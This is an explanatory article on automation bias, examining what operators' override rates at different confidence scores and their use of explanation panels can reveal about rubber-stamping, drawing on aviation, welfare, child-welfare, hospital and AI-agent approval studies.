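# Detecting automation bias from operators' behaviour: override rates by confidence and the use of explanations

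## What is automation bias, and what does a decision log record?

Automation bias is the habit of relying on an automated recommendation instead of looking for evidence and weighing it oneself. It can arise wherever a computer advises and a person decides, as when a radiologist reads scans with detection software or a bank employee works with a credit model. Many organisations now have a person, the operator, accept or override each recommendation from an AI system, sometimes because a law requires it. They expect the operator to catch the system's mistakes. An operator who agrees by reflex catches none of them, but leaves nearly the same records as one who checked every case and found nothing wrong.

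### Origins of the term

The term "automation bias" dates from the 1990s. *Why are people's decisions sometimes worse with computer support?* (Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues, 2009) traces it to work on pilots in a simulated flight by Kathleen Mosier, a researcher at NASA's Ames centre. In *Automation Bias*, a study of airline cockpits, Mosier, the psychologist Linda Skitka and colleagues apply the term to errors that people make when they use automated cues as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". A heuristic is a mental shortcut. This one usually works because the cues are usually right, but it fails when the automation is wrong or silent.

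Those two occasions produce the two kinds of error. *Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA on the collaboration, describes an experiment that measured both. Eighty students flew a simplified flight task on a desktop computer. They used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target while watching a map and a set of gauges, and they pressed a button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a waypoint. Half of them had an automated aid that announced these events and told them what to do. Out of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction on another six. Skitka told the students with the aid that it could fail but that the gauges and map never would.

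An omission error means missing a problem because the system did not flag it. For example, a gauge enters the red zone, the aid gives no alert, and the student does nothing. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, compared with 0.18 for students without it. A commission error means following a wrong recommendation. For example, the aid reports that a gauge is in the red when it clearly reads normal, and the student presses the button. On average, the students followed 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, and 23% followed all six, even though the correct information was on the same screen.

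The aid still helped overall. Students who had it responded correctly to about 89% of events, compared with about 84% for those who worked alone. People can show automation bias and still perform better with an aid than without one, so finding the bias is not by itself a reason to remove the aid.

The pattern also appears with newer tools. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people annotated data with AI assistance. Participants were less likely to correct the AI's wrong suggestions when a correction took extra effort, or when they already thought well of AI. If a review screen needs one click to accept and a typed reason to override, operators will accept some suggestions because overriding takes more effort.

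### Complacency, justified reliance and algorithm aversion

Complacency means monitoring too little because all seems well. It describes a person's attention over time, whereas automation bias describes how a person reached a decision. The two often occur together, and Mosier and Skitka themselves attribute omission errors to reduced vigilance. Alberdi and colleagues think the word "complacency" is harmful because researchers don't agree on what it is or how to measure it, and because using it blames the operator for what may be a fault in the tool. They cite Wickens and Dixon, who argue that operators often know an aid is unreliable and rely on it anyway, to save their attention for other tasks.

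Their own evidence comes from breast screening, where software marks suspicious areas on X-rays for an expert reader to judge. The software reduced some readers' errors on some cases and increased other readers' errors on other cases, and these effects could occur even when readers openly distrusted the tool. A reader can also miss a cancer without relying on the software at all, because explaining away its many false prompts leaves less time to search the rest of the image.

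Similarly, Skitka's students followed most of the wrong instructions, yet in a questionnaire after the flights they estimated that the aid's instructions had been right only about 82% of the time, when the true figure was 94%. Asking operators how much they trust a system is therefore a doubtful way to detect the bias. Alberdi and colleagues review studies in which stated trust predicts how often people use a tool, but someone can use a tool often and still catch its errors.

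Reliance can also be justified. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), an experiment with cadets at the United States Military Academy, treats automation bias as monitoring a system less than its accuracy or the importance of the task warrants. In the paper's usage, confidence is justified when a person's expectations match the system's real accuracy. By that standard, the same behaviour can be sensible with one system and negligent with another, which is one reason a long run of acceptances does little to show whether an operator is biased.

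The experiment also shows how researchers count cases of automation bias. Respondents identified an aircraft as friendly or hostile, saw advice, and could then change their answer. When the advice contradicted the first answer, Kahn and colleagues coded switching to a wrong recommendation as automation bias and rejecting a correct one as algorithm aversion. The other two outcomes were correct use and correct rejection. They limited this test to images that showed enough for respondents to check the advice themselves.

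That coding is based on the outcome. A respondent who looks again at the wing, misjudges its shape and switches to the wrong answer gets the same label as one who switches without looking. Mosier and Skitka define automation bias by how a person reaches a decision, so only the second respondent shows it. The difference matters for anyone working from logs, because an organisation can score outcomes once it learns the right answers, but it has only traces of the operator's reasoning.

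Algorithm aversion is the opposite of automation bias. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in *Algorithm Aversion*, gave this name to people's preference for human forecasts over a more accurate algorithm's. In their first study, 361 participants played admissions officers and forecast how well business students would do. Some first watched a statistical model make 15 forecasts and saw how each turned out. All participants then chose whether their own forecasts or the model's would determine their pay over ten more rounds. Across the five studies, people who had seen the model make forecasts were less likely to choose it, even when they had seen it outperform a human. Dietvorst and colleagues conclude that people lose confidence in an algorithm faster than in a person after seeing both make the same mistake.

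Wrongly rejecting a system's output can do as much harm as automation bias. According to Kahn and colleagues, when the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, its combat system had correctly identified a civilian aircraft, but the crew rejected the identification. Frequent overrides therefore don't prove good judgment. An operator who lacks one of these failings doesn't necessarily have the other, and a single operator could plausibly show both, approving routine cases without checking and then, after one embarrassing error, overriding every case that resembles it.

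### A caseworker's log

Take an invented benefits office. A caseworker decides applications for housing support with the help of an AI system. For each application the screen shows a recommendation to approve or refuse, a confidence score, and a closed panel that opens on a click to show the system's explanation. The applicant's documents are in a separate filing system. Five rows from one morning's log might look like this:

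| Case | Recommendation | Confidence score | Time shown | Panel opened | Decision | Time decided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1041 | Approve | 97% | 09:02:10 | No | Approve | 09:02:16 |
| 1042 | Refuse | 93% | 09:02:18 | No | Refuse | 09:04:51 |
| 1043 | Approve | 58% | 09:04:55 | Yes | Refuse | 09:07:40 |
| 1044 | Refuse | 61% | 09:07:44 | No | Refuse | 09:07:52 |
| 1045 | Refuse | 95% | 09:07:56 | Yes | Approve | 09:11:20 |

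An override is a final decision that differs from the system's recommendation. The caseworker overrode the system on cases 1043 and 1045 and accepted its recommendations on the other three.

The confidence score is the system's stated probability that its recommendation on a case is right. It is easy to confuse with a risk score, which in lending might be a 3% chance that the applicant will default. A recommendation to either approve or refuse the loan could have a confidence score of 95%.

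How far a confidence score can be trusted depends on calibration, the match between stated confidence and actual accuracy. If the system is well calibrated, then of 200 recommendations scored at 90%, about 180 are right and about 20 are wrong. If only 150 are right, the system is overconfident, and a caseworker who trusts its scores will check too little. Calibration can only be judged over a group of cases, because no single case can confirm or refute a score of 90%.

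In a system like this one, an explanation is typically a short list of the factors that weighed most in the recommendation. For case 1045, the panel might show "declared income above the limit; no dependants; previous claim refused". The caseworker can see from this which factors influenced the recommendation, but has to open the payslip to find out whether the income figure is correct. Verification means checking a recommendation against evidence that does not come from the recommendation itself. Reading the panel is therefore not verification, though it may help the caseworker decide which document to open.

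### What the log leaves out

The log doesn't record what the caseworker read or already knew. While the panel stayed closed for two and a half minutes on case 1042, the caseworker may have been going through bank statements in the filing system or talking to a colleague. Six seconds on case 1041 looks careless unless the caseworker had spoken to the applicant the day before and remembered the file. A click on the panel proves little more than that the panel opened.

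The log also doesn't record what the caseworker thought, so it can't distinguish between Skitka's two accounts of commission errors. People may act without looking for any other information, or they may notice contrary information and discount it in favour of the machine's. Suppose the refusal on case 1042 was wrong. The row could be the same whether the caseworker never opened the payslip or read it and sided with the system anyway. A caseworker who never opened it needs a reason to look, while one who read it needs a reason to believe what it shows.

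The five rows also don't show which recommendations were correct, so we can't use them to tell a commission error from a sound acceptance. Omission errors are even harder to see. If an applicant has filed a second claim under a different spelling of their name and the system raises no warning, the log records the caseworker's approval as another agreement.

An organisation can record more than this. *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (2026), a scheme for recording work that people and AI agents share, lets a reviewer approve a draft, reject it with a reason, override it with tracked changes, abstain or escalate. It stores the agent's draft, the person's final version and the reason for the change separately. It also marks whether an edit preserved the agent's underlying decision, which distinguishes a caseworker who rewords a refusal letter from one who grants the claim. These fields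 make disagreement much easier to interpret, but they help less with agreement because a one-click approval leaves no edit to examine.

A decision log records only a small part of what operators do, and even a complete record would not show whether their oversight works. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), a study of 36 people overseeing AI agents that wrote code, found that participants ran tests and looked over the results without obtaining the evidence they needed to reveal a hidden defect. Their confidence stayed level from task to task, while their success at finding defects varied widely. The study therefore distinguishes between how well people think they are overseeing, what they do, and whether the oversight works.

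Interviewing operators afterwards can supplement the log, but they may misremember what they saw. The pilots Mosier and colleagues studied were prone to "remember" cues they had expected but that had not been there. An operator can therefore sincerely report checking evidence that never appeared on the screen.

### Two signals of bias

Organisations have many decision logs, and two patterns in them look like signs of automation bias. An operator who overrides high-confidence and low-confidence recommendations at the same rate seems to be ignoring the confidence score, since low-confidence recommendations should be wrong more often. An operator who accepts recommendations without consulting the explanation seems to be trusting the system without checking its reasons.

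Kahn and colleagues use reasoning similar to that behind the first signal. Their cadets switched more readily when the adviser was described as extensively tested than when testing was described as still under way, and the researchers interpreted this sensitivity as a sign of justified confidence. The second signal appears in *Measuring What Matters* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI tools that help people search for homes. It defines an explanation engagement rate as how often users read, expand or interact with explanations, and calls low engagement together with high acceptance "the most reliable quantitative signal of a trust calibration problem". That is a strong claim to base on clicks, and case 1042 shows one way it could be wrong.

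Both signals track how the operator uses what the system supplies, such as the score and the panel. A caseworker who ignores these and checks the payslip directly would look bad on both signals, even though the office wants that kind of independent checking. Someone who studies the score and the panel on every case but never opens a document would look good.

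## Why does the overall override rate say so little?

The overall override rate, the share of all recommendations that the operator overrides, is the easiest figure to take from a decision log. It combines how often the operator rejects wrong recommendations, as the organisation wants, with how often the operator mistakenly rejects right ones. A manager therefore can't conclude from a 1% override rate that a caseworker approves recommendations without looking.

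### The two parts of the rate

With P standing for probability, the rate breaks down like this:

override rate = P(wrong) × P(override if wrong) + P(right) × P(override if right)

P(wrong) is the system's error rate on the cases the operator sees, and P(right) is 1 − P(wrong). The two override probabilities describe the operator. A careful operator often overrides wrong recommendations and rarely overrides right ones. The difference between the two override probabilities is the operator's error discrimination.

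Suppose the system in the benefits office makes 1,000 recommendations and 50 of them are wrong. Two caseworkers, Anna and Ben, each review all 1,000 and override 50. Anna overrides 40 wrong recommendations and 10 right ones. Ben chooses his 50 at random. Since one recommendation in 20 is wrong, he can expect to override two or three wrong ones and 47 or 48 right ones.

For Anna, the formula gives 5% × 80% + 95% × 1.05%, which is 4% plus 1%, or 5%. For Ben, it gives 5% × 5% + 95% × 5%, which is also 5%.

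| Caseworker | Wrong recommendations overridden (of 50) | Right recommendations overridden (of 950) | Override rate | Error discrimination | Wrong final decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 40 | 10 | 5% | About 79 points | 20 |
| Ben (on average) | 2.5 | 47.5 | 5% | 0 | 95 |
| Someone who accepts everything | 0 | 0 | 0% | 0 | 50 |

The last column is based on the assumption that staff can only approve or refuse, so reversing a wrong recommendation always produces the right decision. On that assumption, Ben makes nearly twice as many wrong decisions as someone who never overrides. If a manager pressed staff to override more without giving them better ways to find errors, more of them could end up working like Ben.

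### Why fixed alarm thresholds fail

Whether an override rate is low depends on how often the system is wrong. Suppose an organisation investigates any operator who overrides fewer than 5% of recommendations. If the system is wrong in 1% of cases, an operator who overrides every error and nothing else has an override rate of 1% and is investigated. If the system is wrong in 20% of cases, an operator who overrides 6% of recommendations is not investigated. Even if all those overrides corrected errors, the operator accepted wrong recommendations in 14% of cases and so missed 70% of the system's errors.

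An organisation that knows its system's accuracy can use this reasoning as a one-sided test. If the override rate is below the error rate, the operator must have missed errors, and the share of cases in which that happened is at least the difference between the two rates. An override rate at least as high as the error rate doesn't show that the operator caught the errors. When both rates are 5%, the operator may have caught every error and overturned nothing else, like an improved Anna, or caught no errors and overturned about 5.3% of the right recommendations. Even with the error rate known, the formula has two unknowns, and the log gives only their weighted sum. The same problem arises within a group of cases that have similar confidence scores.

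The accuracy figure also has to match the operator's own cases and the current version of the system. A team that handles the complicated claims will probably see more system errors than other teams and should override more often. If an update cuts the system's error rate from 5% to 2% and Anna works exactly as before, her override rate falls to about 2.6%. A manager watching the trend might think she had stopped paying attention.

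### Polish job centres

From 2014 to 2019, Polish job centres used an algorithm to sort unemployed people into three "profiles of assistance", which determined the help they could apply for. Profile II gave access to the widest range of services. Profile III, which covered about a third of people, gave access to almost none. The algorithm scored the answers to 24 questions. Eight answers came from existing records, and a counsellor filled in the other 16 during an interview. The counsellor could then accept or change the resulting profile.

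Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, in *Changing social citizenship through information technology*, cite ministry figures showing that counsellors changed 0.58% of profiles. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Mazur (2025), in *Politics and algorithmic articulation of law*, put the correction rate below 4%. Either rate would trigger an alarm set for override rates below 5%. Delobelle, Scott and colleagues, in *Time to Question if We Should*, conclude from an acceptance rate of 99.4% that the system ran almost automatically.

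They add, however, that staff accepted even profiles they knew were wrong. A counsellor who does that has weighed the evidence and disagrees with the system, so the acceptance isn't automation bias. It is still a failure of oversight, and the unemployed person still gets the wrong profile.

Counsellors had reasons to leave a profile unchanged even if they doubted it. They had to type a justification for changing a profile, but not for accepting one. The ministry could inspect every change, and the software warned them that "all the changes of profiles are registered in the system". According to AlgorithmWatch's *Poland*, an article on the government's decision to scrap the system, the main reason counsellors left profiles unchanged was that they had too little time to think each case through, though they also worried that their supervisors would hold a decision against them if someone later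 questioned it. EDPS's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a briefing from the EU's data protection supervisor, notes that operators in general may hesitate to reject a recommendation for fear of what will happen if it turns out to be correct.

Overriding a wrong recommendation takes two steps, noticing the error and being willing to act on it. A counsellor who notices 80% of errors but acts on only one in 20 of those overrides 4% of wrong profiles. A counsellor who notices only 4% but acts on every one has the same override rate. Training in how to spot errors might help the second counsellor, but the first needs managers who don't hold corrections against the people who make them.

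Some of the counsellors' influence was also missing from the log. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska (2022), in *When a Human Says "No" to a Computer*, found that staff were critical of the algorithm yet reluctant to override it, and that they sometimes worked around it without openly correcting it, for example through the answers they entered. The questionnaire offered 22 possible obstacles to finding work, but homelessness was not among them, so some counsellors chose the nearest option, such as "too much competition". Another approach was to make sure that a homeless person ended up in profile III whatever the score. If a counsellor steers the answers towards a profile and then accepts it, the log records agreement with a recommendation that the counsellor largely produced.

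Even so, the counsellors may not have been judging carefully. In December 2014 the average interview took 5.2 minutes, or about 20 seconds for each question the counsellor had to fill in. Haste, fear and quiet manipulation could each produce a low override rate, and this one probably reflects some of each.

The share of operators who have ever overridden the system is not much use either, because a single override is enough to be counted. In Poland 49.3% of counsellors had changed at least one profile, far above the 0.58% override rate, but the two figures can describe the same behaviour. In 2014 there were on average 234 unemployed people for each counsellor, and 0.58% of 234 is between one and two changes.

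There was also no standard for what made a profile right. The law called for help "appropriate" to a person's needs. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Mazur found that the ministry had instead adjusted the scoring formula to put about 60% of people in profile II and 20% in each of the others, and later changed the target to 70% and 15%. It did no statistical analysis to match the profiles to people's needs, and did not try to estimate their chances of finding work. Without a standard, P(wrong) in the formula for the override rate has no value, so no one could work out how often counsellors should have disagreed.

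### The Home Office's IPIC tool

The UK Home Office uses a tool called Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC) to recommend people for particular immigration decisions or enforcement action. Privacy International's *Automating the hostile environment* describes how the campaign group obtained documents about IPIC after a year of freedom of information requests. In August 2025 the group complained to the UK's data protection regulator about the personal data that IPIC and a second tool process, as set out in its *Complaint against the UK’s automated recommendation tools in immigration operations*.

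A document from that regulator, the ICO, gives the Home Office's account that IPIC only makes recommendations, that a member of staff accepts or rejects each one, and that there are "no targets on levels of accept and rejects". Without targets, staff have one less reason to accept a recommendation regardless of its merits. But if staff are asked for a written reason only when they reject a recommendation, as with the Polish software, the extra effort still encourages them to accept.

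The Home Office's description also shows how the rejection rate could change even if staff behaved as before. IPIC's rules start from the widest pool of records, which managers can narrow to suit operational demands. A wide pool is likely to include more people for whom the suggested action is unsuitable, so conscientious staff should reject recommendations more often. When managers narrow the pool, the rejection rate should fall. Comparing two months of IPIC decisions therefore requires knowing how managers had set the filters in each.

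### Hospital drug alerts

Prescribing software in hospitals produces the opposite pattern. Doctors override most of its alerts about possible dangers such as allergies and drug interactions, and when reviewers check the overrides against patients' records, they judge many of them appropriate. The patient may have taken the two drugs together for years without trouble, or the doctor may already have arranged the blood tests that make the combination safe.

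Here the system is often wrong for the particular patient, because its designers would rather issue many needless warnings than miss a danger. Suppose that 900 of every 1,000 alerts in a hospital don't matter for the patient. A doctor who overrides exactly those 900 has an override rate of 90% and makes no mistakes. A doctor who dismisses 90% of alerts without reading them has the same rate, but can expect to dismiss 90 of the 100 that mattered. An upper limit on overrides would flag both doctors, just as a lower limit in the benefits office would flag both a careless caseworker and one whose system is very accurate.

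The rate also covers only prescriptions that triggered an alert. If the software misses a dangerous combination and the doctor prescribes it because no alert appeared, the rate doesn't include the resulting omission error.

### Child-welfare screeners and wrong scores

To estimate both parts of the override rate, a researcher needs cases in which the system is known to have been wrong. A software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, provided such cases. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) examines staff on the county's child-welfare hotline, who decide which reports of possible abuse or neglect to investigate, or "screen in".

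In August 2016 the county gave these screeners a tool that used public records on the family to score each report from 1 to 20. A high score meant a high risk that the child would later be reported again or placed outside the home. If the placement score was 18 or more, the tool labelled the report a "mandatory screen-in", and a screener needed a supervisor's approval to leave it uninvestigated.

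The county later discovered that some database queries had been returning zeros in place of the real values, so screeners had seen scores that differed, usually slightly but sometimes greatly, from the correct ones. De-Arteaga and colleagues recalculated the scores and compared them with the scores screeners had seen and the decisions they had made up to December 2017. They left out reports that the law required the county to investigate and those that belonged to an open investigation, because screeners had no choice in these cases. Their data covered 11,802 reports.

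Here too, the overall rate did not show that the tool had changed screeners' decisions. Screeners investigated about 45% of reports both before and after the tool arrived, probably because the county investigated as many as its staff could handle. But they chose different reports once they had the tool. Among reports whose correct score put them in the mandatory group, the share investigated rose from 58% to 71%.

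Screeners also followed wrong scores less often than right ones. They investigated 66% of all reports that carried the mandatory label, but only 57% of those that carried it by mistake, so they overrode 34% of all the labels and 43% of the mistaken ones. Because the 34% includes the mistaken labels, the override rate for correct labels must have been lower, which puts error discrimination at a modest figure of more than 9 percentage points. Screeners still investigated more than half of the reports that were labelled by mistake.

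The difference was larger when the displayed score was too low. Among reports with a displayed score between 11 and 15, screeners investigated almost 60% of those whose correct score was higher, compared with about 30% of the rest. Later events supported these choices, since social workers offered services to the family in more than half of the underscored reports that screeners investigated, compared with 15% of the other investigated reports in the same range. When the displayed score was too high, a comparable difference appeared only among the highest scores.

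These results are evidence that people don't simply obey an algorithm, but weaker evidence that screeners noticed its errors. Among reports that belonged in the mandatory group, the share investigated was roughly the same however low the displayed score was. De-Arteaga and colleagues take this to mean that screeners used other information to recognise the high-risk cases. But a screener who heard something alarming on the phone might have sent the case for investigation without considering the score. That would be good judgement about the child, but it wouldn't show that the screener could tell a wrong score from a right one.

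"Wrong" in this study also means only that the displayed score differed from the model's intended score, which could itself be inaccurate for a given family. The errors were not randomly assigned, so the affected reports may have differed from the others in ways that screeners could see. Social workers visited only the families whose reports screeners had sent on, so the study has no comparable outcome for the rest.

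The screeners were unusually well placed to catch this kind of error. They had the caller's account, could look up the correct family history in the county's data system, and had learned the job without a score. AP's *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), draft guidance from the Dutch data protection authority, gives a similar example, in which an algorithm treats an unusually large sum as a sign of fraud and a person sees that someone has misplaced a comma. An operator who sees only the data the algorithm used, or who has never done the work unaided, may well do worse. De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether screeners hired after the tool arrived would behave the same way.

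### Approving and interrupting AI agents

An AI agent takes actions, such as running commands or editing files, rather than just giving advice. Its user may have to approve each action beforehand, and may also be able to interrupt the agent while it works. An approval rate doesn't count these interruptions.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) measured automatic approval and interruptions in Claude Code, the company's programming agent. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% among users with around 750 sessions. Interruptions also rose, from 5% of turns (single stretches of work by the agent) among users with about ten sessions to around 9% among experienced users. Without the interruption figures, the rise in automatic approval would look like growing complacency. Anthropic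 concludes that experienced users move from checking each step to watching the work and stepping in when something needs attention.

That interpretation is reasonable, but others also fit the data. Experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input. Claude Code also asked for approval by default, so part of the rise in automatic approval may just come from users finding the setting and changing it. And because the figures are averages over groups of users, they don't show that the people who stopped approving each action were the same ones who interrupted more.

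Users also interrupt agents for reasons other than catching an error. When Anthropic used its model to classify the reasons for interruptions, 32% were to supply missing technical context or corrections, 17% were because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7% were because the user already had enough help to carry on alone. Like an override rate, an interruption rate therefore needs to be broken down by whether the agent was going wrong.

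The approval rate for individual actions is also easy to misread. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), Anthropic reports that users approved 97% of requests for permission to act but rejected 39% of the agent's plans. Anthropic argues that such a high approval rate suggests many users were clicking by reflex. But if 99% of the requests were harmless, a perfect reviewer would have approved 99%. Users may also reject a plan because they prefer another approach, which is seldom a reason to refuse a routine command. The gap between the 3% and 39% rejection rates could reflect differences in what users were reviewing as well as in how carefully they reviewed it.

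The company got stronger evidence by planting an error. It showed each of 1,053 paid testers one clearly dangerous command among ordinary requests, and 13.6% of them refused it. That is a direct estimate of P(override if wrong), although the testers worked in a test environment and had no code of their own to protect.

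## How should override rates change with the system's confidence?

If a system is well calibrated, about 400 of every 1,000 recommendations it scores at 60% are wrong, compared with about 50 of every 1,000 it scores at 95%. How much more often a careful operator should override at 60% depends mainly on how much the operator can learn from the case and how serious each kind of mistake is.

### The evidence an override needs

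Suppose the benefits system recommends approving a claim and gives a calibrated confidence score of c. Before the caseworker opens any document, the odds that the recommendation is right are c/(1 − c), which is 1.5 to 1 at a score of 60% and 19 to 1 at 95%.

The caseworker then finds an unexplained deposit in the applicant's bank statement. The weight this deserves depends on its likelihood ratio: the probability of finding such a deposit if the recommendation is wrong, divided by the probability of finding it if the recommendation is right. If deposits like this turn up in 30% of wrong approvals and 3% of right ones, the ratio is 10 to 1. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, combines the deposit with the score:

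odds that the recommendation is wrong = likelihood ratio × (1 − c)/c

If both kinds of mistake are equally bad, the caseworker should override when the odds that the recommendation is wrong are above 1, which happens when the likelihood ratio exceeds c/(1 − c). At a score of 60%, the recommendation has an 87% chance of being wrong given the deposit, so the caseworker should override. At 95%, the chance is only 34%, so a careful caseworker who noticed the deposit would still accept the recommendation.

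The multiplication is valid only if the deposit is independent of the score once we know the right answer, so that knowing the score as well doesn't help us predict whether such a deposit will turn up. If the system has already read the bank statement, the score reflects the deposit, and a caseworker who counts it again will override too readily. A phone call to the landlord is more likely to provide new information.

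Unequal costs move the threshold. The caseworker should then override when the likelihood ratio exceeds

c/(1 − c) × (cost of overriding a right recommendation)/(cost of accepting a wrong one)

*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026), an experiment with radiologists, uses an equivalent rule for diagnosis. It estimates from participants' choices that the median radiologist treated a false alarm as half as bad as a missed disease. Suppose the benefits office considers wrongly approving a claim half as bad as wrongly refusing one. Overriding a recommendation to refuse, scored at 95%, then requires contrary evidence of only 9.5 to 1, while overriding a recommendation to approve with the same score requires 38 to 1. At 60%, the thresholds are 0.75 to 1 and 3 to 1. A threshold below 1 means that the caseworker should overturn the refusal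 unless the documents support refusing.

### Override rates for four caseworkers

To turn these thresholds into override rates, we need to know how well the operator's evidence separates wrong recommendations from right ones. Signal detection theory, a standard model of how people tell two kinds of case apart, measures this with d' ("d-prime"). *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies the theory to people who have to detect inaccurate or unfair outputs.

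We can summarise everything the caseworker finds in a file as one number, x, which is higher when the file counts more heavily against the recommendation, and assume that across many files x follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) for right recommendations and another, further to the right, for wrong ones. *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) defines d' as the distance between the centres of the two curves in standard deviations, assuming the curves are equally wide. A d' of 0 means the caseworker can't tell wrong recommendations from right ones. With a d' of 1.5, someone choosing between two equally likely answers would be right about 77% of the time.

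Let x be centred on 0 for right recommendations and 1.5 for wrong ones, with a standard deviation of 1. The likelihood ratio at x is then exp(1.5x − 1.125). Setting this equal to c/(1 − c) gives the point above which a careful caseworker should override:

x = 0.75 + ln(c/(1 − c))/1.5

The threshold for overriding is 1.02 at a score of 60% and 2.71 at 95%. Carla, who uses both the file and the score, applies these thresholds. At 60% she overrides 68.4% of wrong recommendations and 15.4% of right ones, so her override rate is 40% × 68.4% + 60% × 15.4%, or about 37%. At 95% she overrides 11.3% of wrong recommendations and 0.3% of right ones, so her rate is about 0.9%.

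Dan reads the files as well as Carla does but never looks at the score. The office has equal numbers of cases at 60% and 95%, so he gives every recommendation the average chance of being right, 77.5%. His threshold is always 1.57, so at either score he overrides 47.0% of wrong recommendations and 5.8% of right ones. Eva reads only the score and overrides every recommendation scored below 70%. Ben still overrides a random 5% of recommendations.

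The table assumes 1,000 cases at each score and treats all errors as equally bad. At a score of 60%, for example, Carla's error discrimination is 68.4% minus 15.4%, or 53 percentage points.

| Caseworker | Override rate at 60% | Override rate at 95% | Error discrimination at 60% | Error discrimination at 95% | Wrong final decisions (of 2,000) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carla (file and score) | 37% | 0.9% | 53 points | 11 points | 266 |
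| Dan (file only) | 22% | 8% | 41 points | 41 points | 328 |
| Eva (score only) | 100% | 0% | 0 | 0 | 650 |
| Ben (chance) | 5% | 5% | 0 | 0 | 505 |
| Someone who accepts everything | 0% | 0% | 0 | 0 | 450 |

Eva's override rate changes most steeply with confidence, yet her results are the worst, so a steep slope doesn't prove that an operator has studied the cases. If wrongly refusing someone is as bad as wrongly approving them, a score above 50% never justifies an override by itself, because the recommendation is still more likely to be right than wrong. Eva's rule would be more defensible for refusals if wrongly refusing someone were twice as bad, because the score alone would then justify overturning refusals scored below about 67%.

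Dan's override rates differ by 14 points even though he has never seen a score, because more of the recommendations at 60% are wrong and he finds more to override. Unequal rates therefore don't prove that the operator read the score. But ignoring the score does harm. Among the 1,000 cases at 95%, Dan makes about 81 wrong decisions, while accepting every recommendation would produce 50. Even Carla makes about 48, so she adds very little at that score, and nearly all the benefit of her work comes from the uncertain cases.

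Ben's equal rates fit an operator whose overrides depend on neither the score nor the case. The override rate at a given score is

P(override if right) + (1 − c) × error discrimination

If an operator overrides wrong recommendations at the same rate at every confidence score, and the same is true of right ones, the gap between their override rates at 60% and 95% is 0.35 times their error discrimination. Dan's error discrimination of 41 points therefore gives a gap of 14 points, and a gap of zero would mean no error discrimination. This may not hold if the operator's treatment of right or wrong recommendations varies with the score. Someone who caught all 50 errors at 95% but only 50 of the 400 at 60%, and overturned nothing else, would have an override rate of 5% at both scores. That would be an odd way to divide their attention, but it could happen if a supervisor insisted on double-checking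 the confident cases.

### How firm is the benchmark?

Carla's rates depend on the chosen d' of 1.5. If her evidence were much weaker, with a d' of 0.5, she should override about 20% of recommendations at 60% confidence and almost none at 95%. With a d' of 3, the rates would be about 40% and 4%, close to the 40% and 5% for someone who overrides every wrong recommendation and no correct ones. An organisation therefore can't use Carla's 37% and 0.9% as targets for its own staff, but in all these cases the override rate falls sharply between 60% and 95% confidence.

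Carla's override rates should also depend on how bad each kind of error is. If wrongly refusing a claim is twice as bad as wrongly approving one, and the scores are calibrated for each kind of recommendation, she should override 50% of refusals scored at 60% and 2.3% of those scored at 95%. For approvals, her rates at the same scores should be 24% and 0.3%. The office should calculate the rates for refusals and approvals separately, because the combined rate could fall less steeply with confidence than either separate rate if the system recommends refusal more often at high scores than at low ones.

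If wrongly accepting a recommendation is as bad as wrongly overriding one, a careful operator's override rate should stay below 2(1 − c), for any d' and without assuming normal distributions. Such an operator overrides only when the recommendation is more likely wrong than right, so more than half of the overrides should correct errors, and only a share 1 − c of the recommendations is wrong. At a score of 95%, the limit is 10%. If a caseworker overrides 15% of recommendations at that score, at least two-thirds of those overrides overturn right answers.

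The direction of the adjustment is the same even when the system gives no numerical score. *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (2023) analyses a system that only raises an alert or stays silent, and finds that the person should accept weaker evidence of a problem after an alert than after silence.

### Innocent reasons for equal rates

The confidence score may not predict errors. If recommendations scored at 95% are wrong as often as those scored at 60%, an operator who detects errors well will override both at the same rate. The equal rates don't indicate a problem with the operator, but the organisation should stop displaying the score until it is fixed. Anyone interpreting the slope of override rate against confidence therefore has to check first that the score is calibrated on the cases this operator handles.

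A hidden score is a weaker explanation for override rates that barely change with confidence. If the screen doesn't show the score, a caseworker like Carla has to work like Dan, and the gap between her override rates shrinks from 36 points to 14. The gap almost disappears if the file also contains little independent evidence. With a d' of 0.5 and no visible score, a careful operator would override about 0.7% of recommendations at 60% confidence and 0.4% at 95%. Few organisations have enough cases to tell those rates apart. This operator is using the evidence sensibly, but there is too little of it for the review to achieve much.

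Operators also override recommendations to follow policy. Suppose the office decides to approve every applicant who has recently left foster care, whatever the system recommends, and this reverses 6% of recommendations at each score. These overrides don't show whether the caseworker looks for errors. They can also hide a real slope, because a caseworker who makes few other overrides will appear to override at nearly the same rate at every score. A reason code for policy overrides would let an analyst exclude them.

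Another possibility is that the operator knows something unrelated to the score. Perhaps 3% of applicants have moved house since they applied, which makes the recommendation wrong, and only the caseworker knows. If the caseworker corrects exactly these cases, the override rate is 3% at both scores. That corrects three in every five errors at 95% confidence, but only three in every 40 at 60%. The caseworker is contributing real knowledge but missing nearly every other kind of mistake, which is a different problem from agreeing by reflex.

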